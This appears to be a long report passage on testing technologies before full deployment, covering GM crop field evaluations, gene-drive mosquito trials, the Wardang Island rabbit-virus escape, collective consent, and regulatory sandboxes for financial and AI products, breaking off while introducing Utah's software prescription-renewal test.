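Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations were an unusually large attempt to find such effects before deployment. Companies wanted to sell beet, maize and oilseed rape genetically modified to survive a herbicide that kills most other plants. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, a senior member of the research team, writes that researchers had tested the crops in small plots and found that the modification itself had little or no ecological effect. But farmers who grew these crops would also change which herbicide they used and when they sprayed it, which could remove weeds that feed insects and birds.

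Small trials had not tested this change in farming practice, though some people had foreseen the problem. The UK Parliament briefing *GM Farm Trials* (September 2000) reports that the government's advisers had warned of a loss of biodiversity and that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds feared a further fall in bird numbers. Campaigners' specific objections to the evaluations were mostly about drifting pollen and the design of the study. The industry had agreed in November 1999 not to plant the crops widely until the government was satisfied that it had assessed the risks, so deployment had to wait for the trial.

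The researchers split each field into halves of up to ten hectares. Farmers grew the modified crop on one half, following industry guidelines, and a conventional crop on the other, using their normal methods. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds in the soil, slugs, spiders, butterflies and other organisms. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003) calculated in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations* that about 60 fields per crop over three years would be enough for useful results. For the spring-sown crops, the study had more than three times as many replicates as any of 82 comparable ecological experiments. The team started work in April 1999, compared the spring-sown crops from 2000 to 2002, and published the results in October 2003.

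Weeds declined in the modified beet and spring oilseed rape, leaving less food for the animals that depended on them. Farmers usually spray conventional beet and rape near sowing, so weeds that come up later can survive under the crop and shed seed. The new herbicides killed these weeds too. Modified maize had more weeds than conventional maize, because the conventional herbicides were already very effective. Squire and his colleagues attributed the effects to how farmers managed the fields, not to the genetic modification. The effects were small compared with the differences between beet, maize and rape.

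According to CORDIS's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, the government's advisers warned in January 2004 that growing the modified beet and rape the way they were grown in the trials would harm weed populations and probably farmland birds. They thought farmers could grow the maize, provided they used the same methods as in the trials.

Even this study could not detect every late or large-scale effect. Each field took part for one season, while a typical crop rotation lasts four years. Suppose a farmer grows the modified crop every fourth year, each crop leaves 20% fewer weed seeds in the soil, and nothing restores them. Only about a third of the seeds would remain after the fifth crop. The researchers were also working out what would happen if most of the crops grown between cereals were herbicide-tolerant. Supporters of the crops argued that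 farmers could compensate by leaving more weeds elsewhere. Squire replied that no experiment could test this claim and that farmers' past behaviour gave little reason to believe it.

The favourable result for maize depended on the herbicide farmers were using at the time. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* points out that the conventional maize was sprayed with atrazine, which the European Union no longer approves. Compared with maize sprayed with a weaker herbicide, the modified maize might have done worse. One season on half a field also can't reveal whether weeds will become resistant to herbicides. *Integrated weed management systems with herbicide-tolerant crops in the European Union* (2016) describes concern that the farming practices used with these crops speed up the evolution of such resistance.

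Seeds of the genetically modified oilseed rape stayed in the soil after the trial. In 2003 the researchers could not guarantee that a new rape crop sown after only two years would be less than 1% modified, and the government asked the farmers not to sow rape in those fields that year.

The trial was held because the crops were genetically modified, although the harm came from the herbicide. *Mitigation of indirect environmental effects of GM crops* (Pidgeon, May and colleagues, 2007) reports that the UK had no procedure for approving new farming practices on the basis of their environmental risk. Farmers had been free to switch from spring to autumn sowing in the 1970s, a change that Squire counts among the causes of the decline in farmland wildlife.

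### Substitutes for a longer or larger trial

Organisers can look for an early indicator, a change that appears before the harm and predicts it. The Farm Scale Evaluations measured weeds and insects rather than waiting for bird numbers to fall. This was reasonable because biologists knew that the birds ate both.

An indicator can be misleading when the technology also affects the harm in some other way. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers later ran a large trial that counted deaths, patients given either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those given a placebo.

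Indicators can also fail because their meaning depends on scale. A loss of seeds in one field may not matter to birds that can feed in the next, but the same loss across a county could starve them. Sometimes people change how they measure the indicator, as when botanists collect more specimens of a plant after hearing that it is a weed, so the records can rise faster than the plant spreads. Organisers should therefore keep measuring the harm itself, even after they have a result from the indicator.

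Organisers could also try the technology on whole communities. In the example of the job seekers, they could give the tool to everyone in ten towns and nobody in ten others, then compare employment in the two groups. This would reveal that the tool creates no jobs. However, users in the same town are not independent observations. With 5,000 users in each of 20 towns and a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes within each town, 100,000 users provide only about as much statistical information as 2,000 independent ones. The comparison also misses effects that cross town boundaries, such as a change in national prices. A whole town may also find it harder to give up a technology than a few volunteers would.

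Models can cover scales that no trial could reach. Firbank and Forcella (2000) describe a model by Watkinson and colleagues, published three years before the field results, that linked weeds in modified sugar beet to farmers' decisions and to the birds that eat weed seeds. Farmers' decisions matter because the birds lose more food if the farmers with the weediest fields adopt the crop first. Such a model can help organisers decide what to measure and estimate how bad the effects of full adoption might be. But it contains only the mechanisms its makers thought of, and field data from a small trial may not show whether its predictions for a whole country are right.

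Organisers can also screen a technology before anyone releases it. In weed risk assessment, officials score a plant on questions about its biology, climate and history as a weed elsewhere, then accept it, reject it or ask for more study. In tests in several regions, Australia's 49-question assessment rejected about 90% of known serious weeds and accepted about 70% of plants known to be harmless. Regulators similarly screen biological control agents by testing which species they attack.

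Because serious weeds are rare, most rejections can be mistakes even with these error rates. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed plants would become serious weeds, and that the questionnaire rejects 90% of those and 10% of the harmless plants. It keeps out 18 weeds and 98 harmless plants, so about 84% of the rejections are mistakes. The screening is still worthwhile if the damage from a serious weed is more than about 5.4 times the benefit from a harmless plant. It also lets in two weeds, so officials still need to monitor the plants they accept.

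Larkin favours treating new plants as harmful until they are shown to be safe. People had deliberately introduced 85% of the species in his study with a known route of entry, mostly as garden plants, so there was an opportunity to screen them. But the lag before a plant spreads makes the error rates of screening uncertain, because some of the plants that testers counted as harmless may not have spread yet. Mesgaran told UC Davis that most models used to assess invasion risk do not account for lags.

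None of these substitutes works when a harm appears late, requires wide use and arises through a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused such a harm. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither very toxic nor flammable, and both claims were true. A trial in one town would have found no harm, because CFCs damage the ozone layer only after large amounts have reached the upper atmosphere. Nobody knew to look for an indicator or build a model until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how the gases could destroy ozone. Organisers can limit how widely people use such a technology or keep an alternative in working order, but they have to justify these measures without any evidence of harm.

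## Gene drives and other trials that can become releases

Keeping a trial small limits the damage only if the technology stays where the organisers put it, and researchers design gene drives to spread. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that an animal passes on to more of its offspring than usual, so it can keep spreading through a wild population after people stop releasing carriers. The best-known proposal would use one against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. According to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026), the disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and 95% of the burden fell on Africa.

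### How a drive spreads from a few animals

Most animals have two copies of each chromosome and pass one of them, at random, to each offspring. A gene on only one copy therefore reaches about half the offspring. Many gene drives raise that share with CRISPR/Cas9, a gene-editing tool made up of a DNA-cutting enzyme and a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a chosen sequence. Researchers insert the genes for both at the spot where the enzyme cuts. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, nearly all the animal's offspring inherit the drive.

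Suppose that copying never fails and that the drive does its carriers no harm. An animal then passes on a chromosome without the drive only if it received one from both parents, so

share of chromosomes without the drive = (share in the previous generation)²

The table shows the share of chromosomes that have the drive, compared with an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms.

| Generation | Ordinary gene, starting at 1% | Drive, starting at 1% | Drive, starting at 0.1% |
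|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% | 23% |
| 12 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Biologists call a gene drive "low-threshold" if it can spread from a very small release. Releasing a tenth as many animals delays such a drive by only three or four generations, or a few months for mosquitoes. Hayes, Hosack and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifying and detecting potentially adverse ecological outcomes* that a single animal could in theory be enough, though it would have to survive and breed.

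Organisers can't rely on natural selection to remove such a drive. If the drive copies itself perfectly, a carrier passes it to all its offspring instead of half. While the drive is rare, it therefore spreads as long as carriers leave more than half as many offspring as other animals do.

*Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to use gene drives against malaria. A replacement drive makes mosquitoes worse at carrying the parasite, while a suppression drive reduces their numbers. One suppression drive disrupts a gene called *doublesex*, and females with two disrupted copies can neither bite nor reproduce. *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* (Saey, 2022) reports that a suppression drive wiped out small caged populations in eight to 12 generations, and that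 it also worked in large cages in Terni, Italy, in 2021.

### What each phase of testing can show

The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends testing in phases, a scheme adapted from the World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes. Researchers write down what the animal must achieve before testing starts. In the report's hypothetical example, the drive has to spread to more than 95% of the target species and cut its numbers by more than 60% within a year of release, and interbreeding with related species nearby must stay below 1% over ten generations. Hayes and colleagues want developers to abandon any animal that fails such criteria.

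The early phases depend on *confinement*, meaning physical, ecological, genetic or technical barriers that keep a trial from spreading beyond its site or users. (The National Academies use the word more narrowly and call physical barriers "containment".) In laboratories and cages, researchers can learn whether the drive copies itself reliably, whether it stays intact over generations, and how well its carriers survive and mate. The barriers at this stage can be very effective; Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that a small insect has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of escaping from a high-security laboratory.

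But a drive can succeed in every cage and still fail outdoors. A cage holds few animals and has no predators, seasons or neighbouring species. Some wild mosquitoes may also have a variant of the target sequence that the enzyme can't cut, which gives them a great advantage when the drive sterilises their rivals. If one chromosome in 10,000 has such a variant, a cage of 600 mosquitoes has about an 11% chance of containing one, while a wild population of a million would have about 200 copies.

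Confined field trials come next, in large outdoor enclosures, on islands, or in places where the species can't survive all year. These trials show how the animals behave in natural weather, and island trials can also show whether released animals find wild mates. The National Academies want researchers to mark the animals visibly, keep traps and insecticide ready, and check beforehand that the insecticide kills the animals. A trial at a site with few inhabitants will seldom show whether people catch less malaria.

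Hayes and colleagues find a weakness in each kind of barrier. Physical barriers have to be removed to make the trial realistic. Distance from wild mates fails if the animal can breed with a relative that nobody considered, or if someone carries it elsewhere. Laboratory strains that can't mate with wild animals are very safe, but for that reason useful only in the early phases. Genetic barriers could stay in place throughout, but nobody has tested them in the field.

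Researchers can measure the effect on disease across seasons and regions only in the last phases, which are staged open releases followed by long-term monitoring. Even then, some harms would appear late. Hayes and colleagues list the possibility that a drive works for years, people lose their immunity to malaria, and resistant mosquitoes then bring the disease back, in which case a three-year trial would have looked successful.

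A few escaped animals carrying a low-threshold drive can eventually have the same effect as a full release, whereas with most technologies, relaxing the barriers a little raises exposure only a little. The step from confined trial to open release is therefore much larger than one would judge from the number of animals.

### Can a self-sustaining drive have a field trial?

A trial is a limited use, but once a low-threshold drive is in a mosquito population that mixes with others, the trial's organisers can no longer limit it. James and colleagues accept that the drive would be hard to remove if it proved harmful, and contrast it with modified crops, which are not meant to spread on their own. On a strict definition of a trial, the first open release is deployment, even if it involves only a hundred mosquitoes.

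The WHO partly concedes that trials of low-threshold gene drives can become releases. Its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), quoted in Connolly (2024), *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, says that field tests of such drives "may better be conceived of as a continuum of expanding releases". The WHO's precedent is biological control, in which people import a pest's natural enemy and expect it to spread and persist. Target Malaria, the research consortium for which Connolly works, acknowledges that this approach requires accepting some risk.

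Releasing a gene drive in stages over a growing area leaves some decisions open. Suppose a drive spreads 20 km a year from the first village, and after five years researchers discover a serious harm. They can cancel every later release, and people 1,000 km away have another 45 years to find a remedy. But the drive already occupies about 31,000 square kilometres, and nobody there can remove it. Since the first release settles whether the region will have the drive, later releases affect only how soon it arrives elsewhere. If vehicles or wind carry mosquitoes long distances, even remote communities have much less time.

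Connolly's slides propose a pilot that fits this situation fairly well. Researchers would observe pairs of similar villages for a year, then release drive mosquitoes in one village of each pair and use the other as a control. They would add pairs until they had enough to measure an effect on malaria. Buffer zones of 5 km would allow for some spread. The comparison would end once the drive reached the control villages, so researchers would have to estimate how fast it spreads to know how long they had. The design is a good way to test whether a drive works, but it does not make withdrawal possible.

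James and colleagues conclude that the main decision about safety should come at the end of laboratory testing, before any mosquito goes outdoors. If nobody can remove a gene drive, the last chance to reject it is before the first open release. Later evidence can still improve how people use it.

Supporters of a release can still argue that the risk is worth taking. A drive that prevented a tenth of malaria deaths would save about 61,000 people a year, so a five-year delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. This is an argument for deploying on laboratory evidence, and organisers who rely on it should say so, because villagers who hear the word "trial" may assume that someone can stop it.

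### How biological control agents are tested

Biological control has the same problem, and its practitioners deal with it mainly by testing what the imported organism might attack besides its target. They usually start with the target's closest relatives and add species that people value. They may cage a weed-eating insect with one test plant and no other food, which is a severe test because a hungry insect is more likely to eat the plant. If it still refuses to feed or can't complete its life cycle, it is unlikely to harm that plant outdoors.

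Researchers test a virus by giving animals high doses by injection or by mouth, then looking for illness, virus or antibodies. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002) describes tests of a rabbit virus on 31 species from Australia and New Zealand, including marsupials, birds and a lizard. None fell ill, and only kiwis developed antibodies, which the researchers attributed to a dose big enough to kill 300,000 rabbits.

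For a gene drive, the closest equivalent is a mating test, because the drive spreads through mating. The *Anopheles gambiae* complex, which includes Africa's most important malaria mosquitoes, has eight species that look almost the same, some of which interbreed. Researchers can measure how readily a drive crosses between them. A crossing may even be welcome here, since several of these species transmit malaria.

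Host tests reveal little about what happens when the agent succeeds. The rabbit virus is useful in Australia, where people introduced the rabbits, but *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) notes that the virus is a serious problem in southern Europe, where endangered lynxes and eagles eat wild rabbits. An agent can pass every test for attacking only its target and still do great harm in a country that needs the target. The WHO's precedent is good evidence that regulators can make decisions about permanent releases, but it doesn't make the release reversible.

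### The escape from Wardang Island

The best-known confined trial to become a release involved the same rabbit virus. Australians had fought introduced rabbits since the nineteenth century. An earlier virus that scientists released in the 1950s killed millions, but the survivors became resistant, and by 1995 Australia had an estimated 300 million rabbits, according to the national science agency CSIRO. Scientists had imported the new virus into a secure laboratory in 1991. After the host tests, they began field trials in March 1995 on Wardang Island, about 4 km off South Australia. They planned to release the virus in 1998 if all went well.

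Cooke and Fenner describe how careful the team was. An electrified fence surrounded a quarantine area of about 50 hectares, with two more fences around each test site and a rabbit-free zone outside. Staff changed their clothes and disinfected their boots. They treated rabbits and burrows with insecticide, treated swamps against mosquitoes, and set fly traps. Every test rabbit wore a radio collar so staff could find its body, even underground, and remove it within a day.

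On 1 July the virus appeared at a site where nobody had introduced it. The team suspected a raven had carried it. They killed the rabbits, paused the experiments and took stricter precautions against scavengers. In a mid-August experiment, the virus stayed within its site. Another experiment began on 13 September, shortly before several warm days, and the virus spread to two other sites. On 29 September staff found a dead rabbit outside the quarantine area. They poisoned rabbits and ripped up burrows there, and the last known case on the island was on 19 October.

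By then the virus was on the mainland. Schwensow and colleagues compare the dates when people found the first dead rabbits with later estimates of when the virus arrived.

| Place | Probable arrival of the virus | First dead rabbit found |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the quarantine area | 24 September | 29 September |
| Point Pearce, on the nearby mainland | About 1 October | 12 October |
| Two inland areas more than 300 km away | Between 12 and 22 October | 25–26 October |

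Officials had a plan for Point Pearce and began killing rabbits there, but early in November they accepted that they could not contain the virus. It had reached Queensland by December, according to *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004).

Flies probably carried the virus. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) reports that blowflies trapped just outside the quarantine area on 24 September later tested positive for it. The winds of 12–14 October could have carried insects to the inland areas. Cooke and Fenner call the evidence strong but circumstantial.

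The team had foreseen insects as a route. Their main mistake was to read too much into the August experiment. It took place in winter, when there were fewer flies, so one run without a breach was weak evidence about the risk in spring. If flies rather than a raven had caused the July breach, the stricter precautions had addressed the wrong route. The team could have waited for another explanation of the breach, or stopped before the warm weather, but one aim of the trial was to compare the seasons.

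The response was also too slow. The virus probably reached the mainland two days after staff found the first dead rabbit outside the quarantine area, and eleven days before anyone found one on the mainland. Withdrawal took 16 weeks in the worked example of the timing condition, but here the organisers would have needed to finish it in days. They might still have prevented the jump inland by collecting more of the carcasses outside the quarantine area, because those left there probably gave flies more virus to pick up in early October.

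The precautions also distorted the result, because staff removed the bodies that flies would have fed on and so suppressed the main way the disease spreads over long distances. Only 13 other rabbits caught the disease from the 14 that staff infected on purpose, which suggested that it spread poorly and might even die out. On the mainland, it advanced by more than 50 km a week in spring and autumn. Any confined trial of something that spreads may underestimate its spread in the same way.

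Many people welcomed the outcome. At Gum Creek, a monitored site in the dry inland, rabbit numbers fell by over 90% in the first epidemic, and Schwensow and colleagues put the national fall at 60%. Plants grew back in the dry regions. The effect was much weaker in cool, wet areas. PestSmart (2020) reports that rabbit numbers in carefully monitored populations had been rising steadily since 2003.

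The good result was due partly to luck and partly to the host tests, which the scientists had finished before they took the virus outdoors. This supports James and colleagues' view that the main safety decision should come before the first field trial. But Australians lost the chance to decide whether to release the virus. A speaker in CSIRO's account says people would have debated the release for much longer if the virus had not escaped. By the time officials asked for public comments in early 1996 and ministers unanimously approved the release, the virus was already killing rabbits in several states.

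### Ways to keep a field trial confined

Islands are the most commonly proposed trial sites. *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (Lanzaro and Kormos, 2025) argues that researchers can safely test low-threshold drives on remote oceanic islands if genetic studies show that the local mosquitoes do not mix with others. This is a stricter condition than Wardang met, since flies could cross 4 km of sea. However, boats and aircraft also carry insects. If one boat left the island every week for three years, and each trip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a drive population elsewhere, the chance of at least one escape would be about 14%. Researchers could reduce this risk by aiming the drive at a DNA sequence that only the island's mosquitoes have, but they would be testing a different drive from the one they want to use on the mainland. An island may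 also have fewer mosquito species than the mainland and a different pattern of malaria.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, to whom Lanzaro and Kormos were replying, prefers drives that spread only above a high threshold. In one design, modified and wild animals are both healthy, but their mixed offspring do badly. The rarer type mates mostly with the other and loses a larger share of its offspring, so the drive spreads only where more than about half the animals carry it. In a village with 10,000 wild mosquitoes, researchers would have to release over 10,000 modified ones. A few strays in the next village would die out, and people could withdraw the drive by releasing enough wild mosquitoes to push it below half.

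A high-threshold drive can have a true field trial. Lanzaro and Kormos object that it is too expensive and too hard to scale up to eliminate malaria from a continent, because it would need large releases in one place after another. They are probably right that it would cost more, but they work on a programme that favours low-threshold drives. A more expensive drive could still be worth having if it were the only one that communities would accept. A better objection is that a trial of a high-threshold drive can't show how fast a low-threshold drive would spread.

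Some drives fade out by themselves. A daisy-chain drive consists of several elements, each of which helps the next to copy itself. Nothing copies the first, so natural selection gradually removes it, and then the others stop spreading in turn. Even simpler trials release modified males without any drive. An earlier edition of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* records broad agreement that field tests should begin with sterile or otherwise self-limiting males, because people can end the effects by halting releases. Staff can use these trials to learn how to rear, release and track mosquitoes. But people would have to repeat the releases to keep malaria down, and testing a drive that disappears in two years can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

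Reversal drives would let people correct a release afterwards by sending out a second drive to replace the first or switch it off. In 2016 the National Academies called this "currently theoretical", and Connolly's slides still listed reversal as a theoretical possibility in 2024. The second drive would have to catch up with the first, would probably leave some modified DNA behind, and could not bring back a species that had declined in the meantime. It would also be another release that nobody could easily withdraw. Researchers can test a reversal drive in cages, but they can't find out whether it works in the wild until there is already a drive there to reverse. Organisers should therefore not count on one when they estimate the reversal window, though they could try one on an island or against a high-threshold drive.

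Of these options, a high-threshold drive is the most practical to withdraw, and a remote island is the best available place to learn about a low-threshold one. The choice depends on what people intend to deploy. If they test a drive that fades to justify releasing one that persists, they won't learn what happens when a drive can't be stopped, which is the most important question, until after the release.

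### Who can refuse

Villagers can't individually opt out of a release of gene-drive mosquitoes the way patients can decline to join a drug trial. Consent therefore has to be collective, and the difficulty is deciding whose consent is needed.

In *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (2020), 43 researchers, including Long and Alphey, promise to develop each trial with local communities and to work out a suitable way of obtaining their consent. They would also agree with neighbouring communities on what counts as safe enough. Before each trial, they would fix its length, define what would trigger countermeasures, and have pesticides and staff ready, a precaution that looks particularly sensible after Wardang.

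These commitments cover only drives that stay local and drives in isolated places. Long and colleagues call anything else an "open release", which would need stricter standards that they do not specify. The agreement therefore leaves out the people with the strongest reason to want a veto, those living where an unconfined drive will spread.

International law gives some protection to people whom a gene drive might reach. Nearly every country except the United States has joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. In 2018 its parties called on governments to consider releasing gene drives, even for experiments, only after assessing the risks of each case and with measures in place to manage them. Where appropriate, governments should also seek or obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The words "where appropriate" and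 "seek or obtain" give a government that wants the trial much discretion. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the convention's agreement on modified organisms, a country must notify its neighbours if it learns of a release that may unintentionally cross the border. Notification is weaker than consent, and lawyers can argue over whether a crossing is unintentional when the drive is designed to spread.

Regional rules could fill the gap. However, Malaria Consortium's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies for malaria control in East Africa* warns that East Africa has no framework for modified mosquitoes that cross borders, and that the lack of one could lead to diplomatic disputes.

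Even a clear refusal may not prevent a release. New Zealand's government helped pay for the research on the rabbit virus, then decided on 2 July 1997 not to use it. By 23 August the virus was on a farm in the South Island. Farmers were deliberately spreading it with carrot bait and the entrails of dead rabbits, and in September the government made this legal. Someone who wanted a gene drive could break a ban even more easily, because releasing a few live mosquitoes might be enough.

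A reasonable rule is to seek agreement from everyone the technology could reach before its organisers could stop it. If a high-threshold drive could spread 10 km before researchers noticed a problem and removed the drive, they would need the agreement of communities within 10 km. For a low-threshold drive that nobody can remove, the area is the mosquito's whole connected range, which may include dozens of countries. Giving each country a veto would let one government keep a life-saving tool from all the others, but without any vetoes a single government could decide for the continent. A regional vote would be a compromise, but African governments would have to agree on its rules before the first release, while every country still has something to bargain over.

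### African trials in late 2026

Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa as of August 2026, according to Think Global Health. In 2022 Saey reported that a drive could be ready for a field test within five to ten years, perhaps in Burkina Faso, Mali, Ghana or Uganda. In April 2024 Connolly described ambitions for field trials within five years.

Burkina Faso looked like the most advanced of these countries until August 2025, when the national authorities ordered Target Malaria to suspend its work there, even though the project had biosafety and environmental approvals and the agreement of the local community. Target Malaria had released a small number of mosquitoes modified to produce mostly male offspring, without a gene drive. At that stage, stopping the releases could still end their effects. If the mosquitoes had carried a low-threshold gene drive, the same order would not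 have stopped the drive from spreading.

In Uganda, Target Malaria is working with regulators and communities and studying strains without a drive, but has no releases planned. Laboratory work is further along in Tanzania, where scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College London have developed mosquitoes that can carry a gene drive and that inhibit malaria parasites taken from local patients. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that researchers promoted the technology at a national conference in June, but the work remains in confinement.

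Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy, in partnership with the University of California Malaria Initiative, where Lanzaro and Kormos work. Think Global Health argues that governments should own such trials and that independent, African-led groups should run them, with developers supplying the mosquitoes and safety data but not judging the results. It also calls for the rules for stopping a trial to be public from the start. For a low-threshold drive, those rules would have to define "stopping" after the mosquitoes have been released.

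## Regulatory sandboxes and their time limits

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised scheme in which firms test a product for a limited time, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Sandboxes rely on the regulator's power to order a firm to stop selling a product, but no order can stop a gene drive from spreading once it has been released. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial services, and more than 50 countries have since introduced their own. In 2020 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, defined sandboxes as tests run "for a limited time and in a limited part of a sector", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses as tools for better regulation*.

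### From application to exit

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm applies with a product it wants to sell in the UK. The firm has to show that the product is new and would benefit consumers, that it needs the sandbox to test the product, and that it is ready to start. Other schemes use similar criteria, and CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, lists those common to five prominent sandboxes.

The firm and the FCA then agree a test plan, which covers the number and type of customers, the length of the test, what the firm will measure, and how it will compensate customers who lose money. A firm without a licence gets a restricted licence for the test only. The firm reports to the FCA during the test, and the FCA can demand extra safeguards. When firms tested software that gave financial advice, for example, qualified advisers checked the advice.

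Each firm also prepares an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to its customers. This is valuable because the firm has to work out how to withdraw the product before anyone depends on it. When the test ends, the firm writes a report and can then apply for a full licence, change the product or give up.

The cap on customers limits the possible harm, but also what the firm can learn. If 500 customers use a product and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 170 on the rate of that harm. Many financial harms also take a long time to appear. Someone who takes out a five-year loan may not default until the third year, long after a six-month test has ended.

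### Waivers, advice and tests in real conditions

Sandboxes differ in how much law they set aside. Utah's AI office, which the state created in 2024, can sign an agreement that exempts a company from particular state rules, reduces its penalties, or gives it time to fix a violation. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules for AI products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can waive its own rules for a test, but not an Act of Parliament.

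Other sandboxes only advise. The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock brings makers of medical AI together with regulators and health service experts to study questions that existing rules leave open, such as how to detect findings a language model has invented. The makers still need ordinary approval before they can sell their products.

The sandboxes under the EU's AI Act are mostly of this advisory kind. The national authority explains how the Act applies to a system, and the firm still has to comply. The Act makes two main concessions. The authority can't fine a firm for breaking the Act if the firm follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, and some public-interest projects may reuse personal data that others collected for a different purpose. The firm remains liable for any damage to third parties. Afterwards it can get written proof of what it did and an exit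 report on the results. Neither document proves that the system complies with the Act, although the bodies that assess compliance should take both into account. A firm may therefore see little reason to show its unfinished product to a regulator.

Sandboxes that waive rules also produce different evidence from those that only give advice. When officials suspend a rule, they can see some of what happens without it. Officials who only advise can find out whether a product meets the rule and whether firms understand it, but not whether the rule is needed.

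The AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily using a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A firm can do this inside or outside a sandbox. For tests outside a sandbox, the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires a plan that sets out the objectives, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring. The national authority has to approve the plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the firm can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

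Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is close to requiring an open reversal window, but it applies to each decision and not to the technology. An employer testing software that screens job applicants could reconsider someone the software had rejected, though this only helps while the job is vacant. The employer could meet the requirement every time and still, after a year, have no staff left who know how to screen applicants without the software.

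The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the scope for such tests. Article 60 used to cover only the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets countries allow tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft. A country that does so must adopt a framework with a compulsory test plan, notify the European Commission, and apply certain conditions from Article 60. The condition on reversing decisions is not one of them, so it does not automatically apply to some of the most physically dangerous tests. The omission is understandable because a collision cannot be reversed, but countries can still write the condition into their own frameworks.

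The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for AI systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so testing a feature on 1% of a platform's users would involve at least 450,000 people. Such a test could reveal quite rare harms within days, but it would also expose more people than most deployments do.

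### Where the durations come from

The table compares six time limits. The last column gives the apparent basis for each.

| Scheme | Time limit | What happens at the end | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Usually 3–6 months | Final report, then a full licence or closure under the exit plan | Partly evidence |
| AI Act sandboxes | No fixed limit; suited to the project's complexity and scale, and extendable | Written proof and exit report | The project |
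| AI Act real-world testing outside a sandbox | 6 months, extendable by 6 | Test ends; the system must comply before sale | Partly evidence, with an administrative ceiling |
| Utah's AI programme (2024 act) | 12 months, extendable by 12 | Ordinary state law applies again | Administrative |
| AI Airlock, second phase | April 2025 to May 2026 | Findings inform guidance; ordinary approval still needed | Programme timetable |
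| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | 2 years, renewable four times, to 10 years in all | Waiver ends, unless Congress has changed the rule | Administrative |

The FCA comes closest to deriving the duration from the evidence it needs. Under its default standards, a test should be long enough, and include enough customers, to produce statistically relevant data. But the standards also suggest three to six months as a starting point for every product, from payment apps to pension services. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, a test may last no longer than its objectives require. This limit makes sense as protection for participants, but there is no minimum, so a firm can stop after three weeks without useful evidence.

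None of the six limits depends on an estimate of when the technology will become hard to withdraw. This does little harm for most financial products, because the regulator can still act years later, but it is a bigger problem for a service that institutions quickly build into their work.

The six-month limit can be tight even for a well-run test. Suppose a firm wants to show that a harm occurs in no more than 1 in 10,000 uses, and the harm takes ten weeks to appear. To have results when the test ends, the firm can count only uses in the first 16 of the 26 weeks, so it needs about 1,900 a week. With the six-month extension, it can count uses in the first 42 weeks and needs about 710 a week. The firm could also stop the test after six months and follow the participants for another ten weeks, but the Act does not require it to wait for those results before selling the system, provided the system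 has passed the required assessment.

Extending a sandbox from six months to twelve does not help detect harms that take longer than a year to appear. For example, neither period is long enough for an employer to learn whether the people its software selects are still in their jobs two years later.

A long time limit can also be a problem. A service whose users double every year would have four times as many after the SANDBOX Act's first two-year term and about 1,000 times as many after ten years. Officials could cap the number of users as a condition of a waiver. Without a cap, the later years of the waiver would be ordinary deployment rather than a trial, and refusing a renewal would mean taking the product away from everyone who had come to rely on it.

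### Prescriptions by software in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a test in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The test covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. State law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, so the company needed a waiver.

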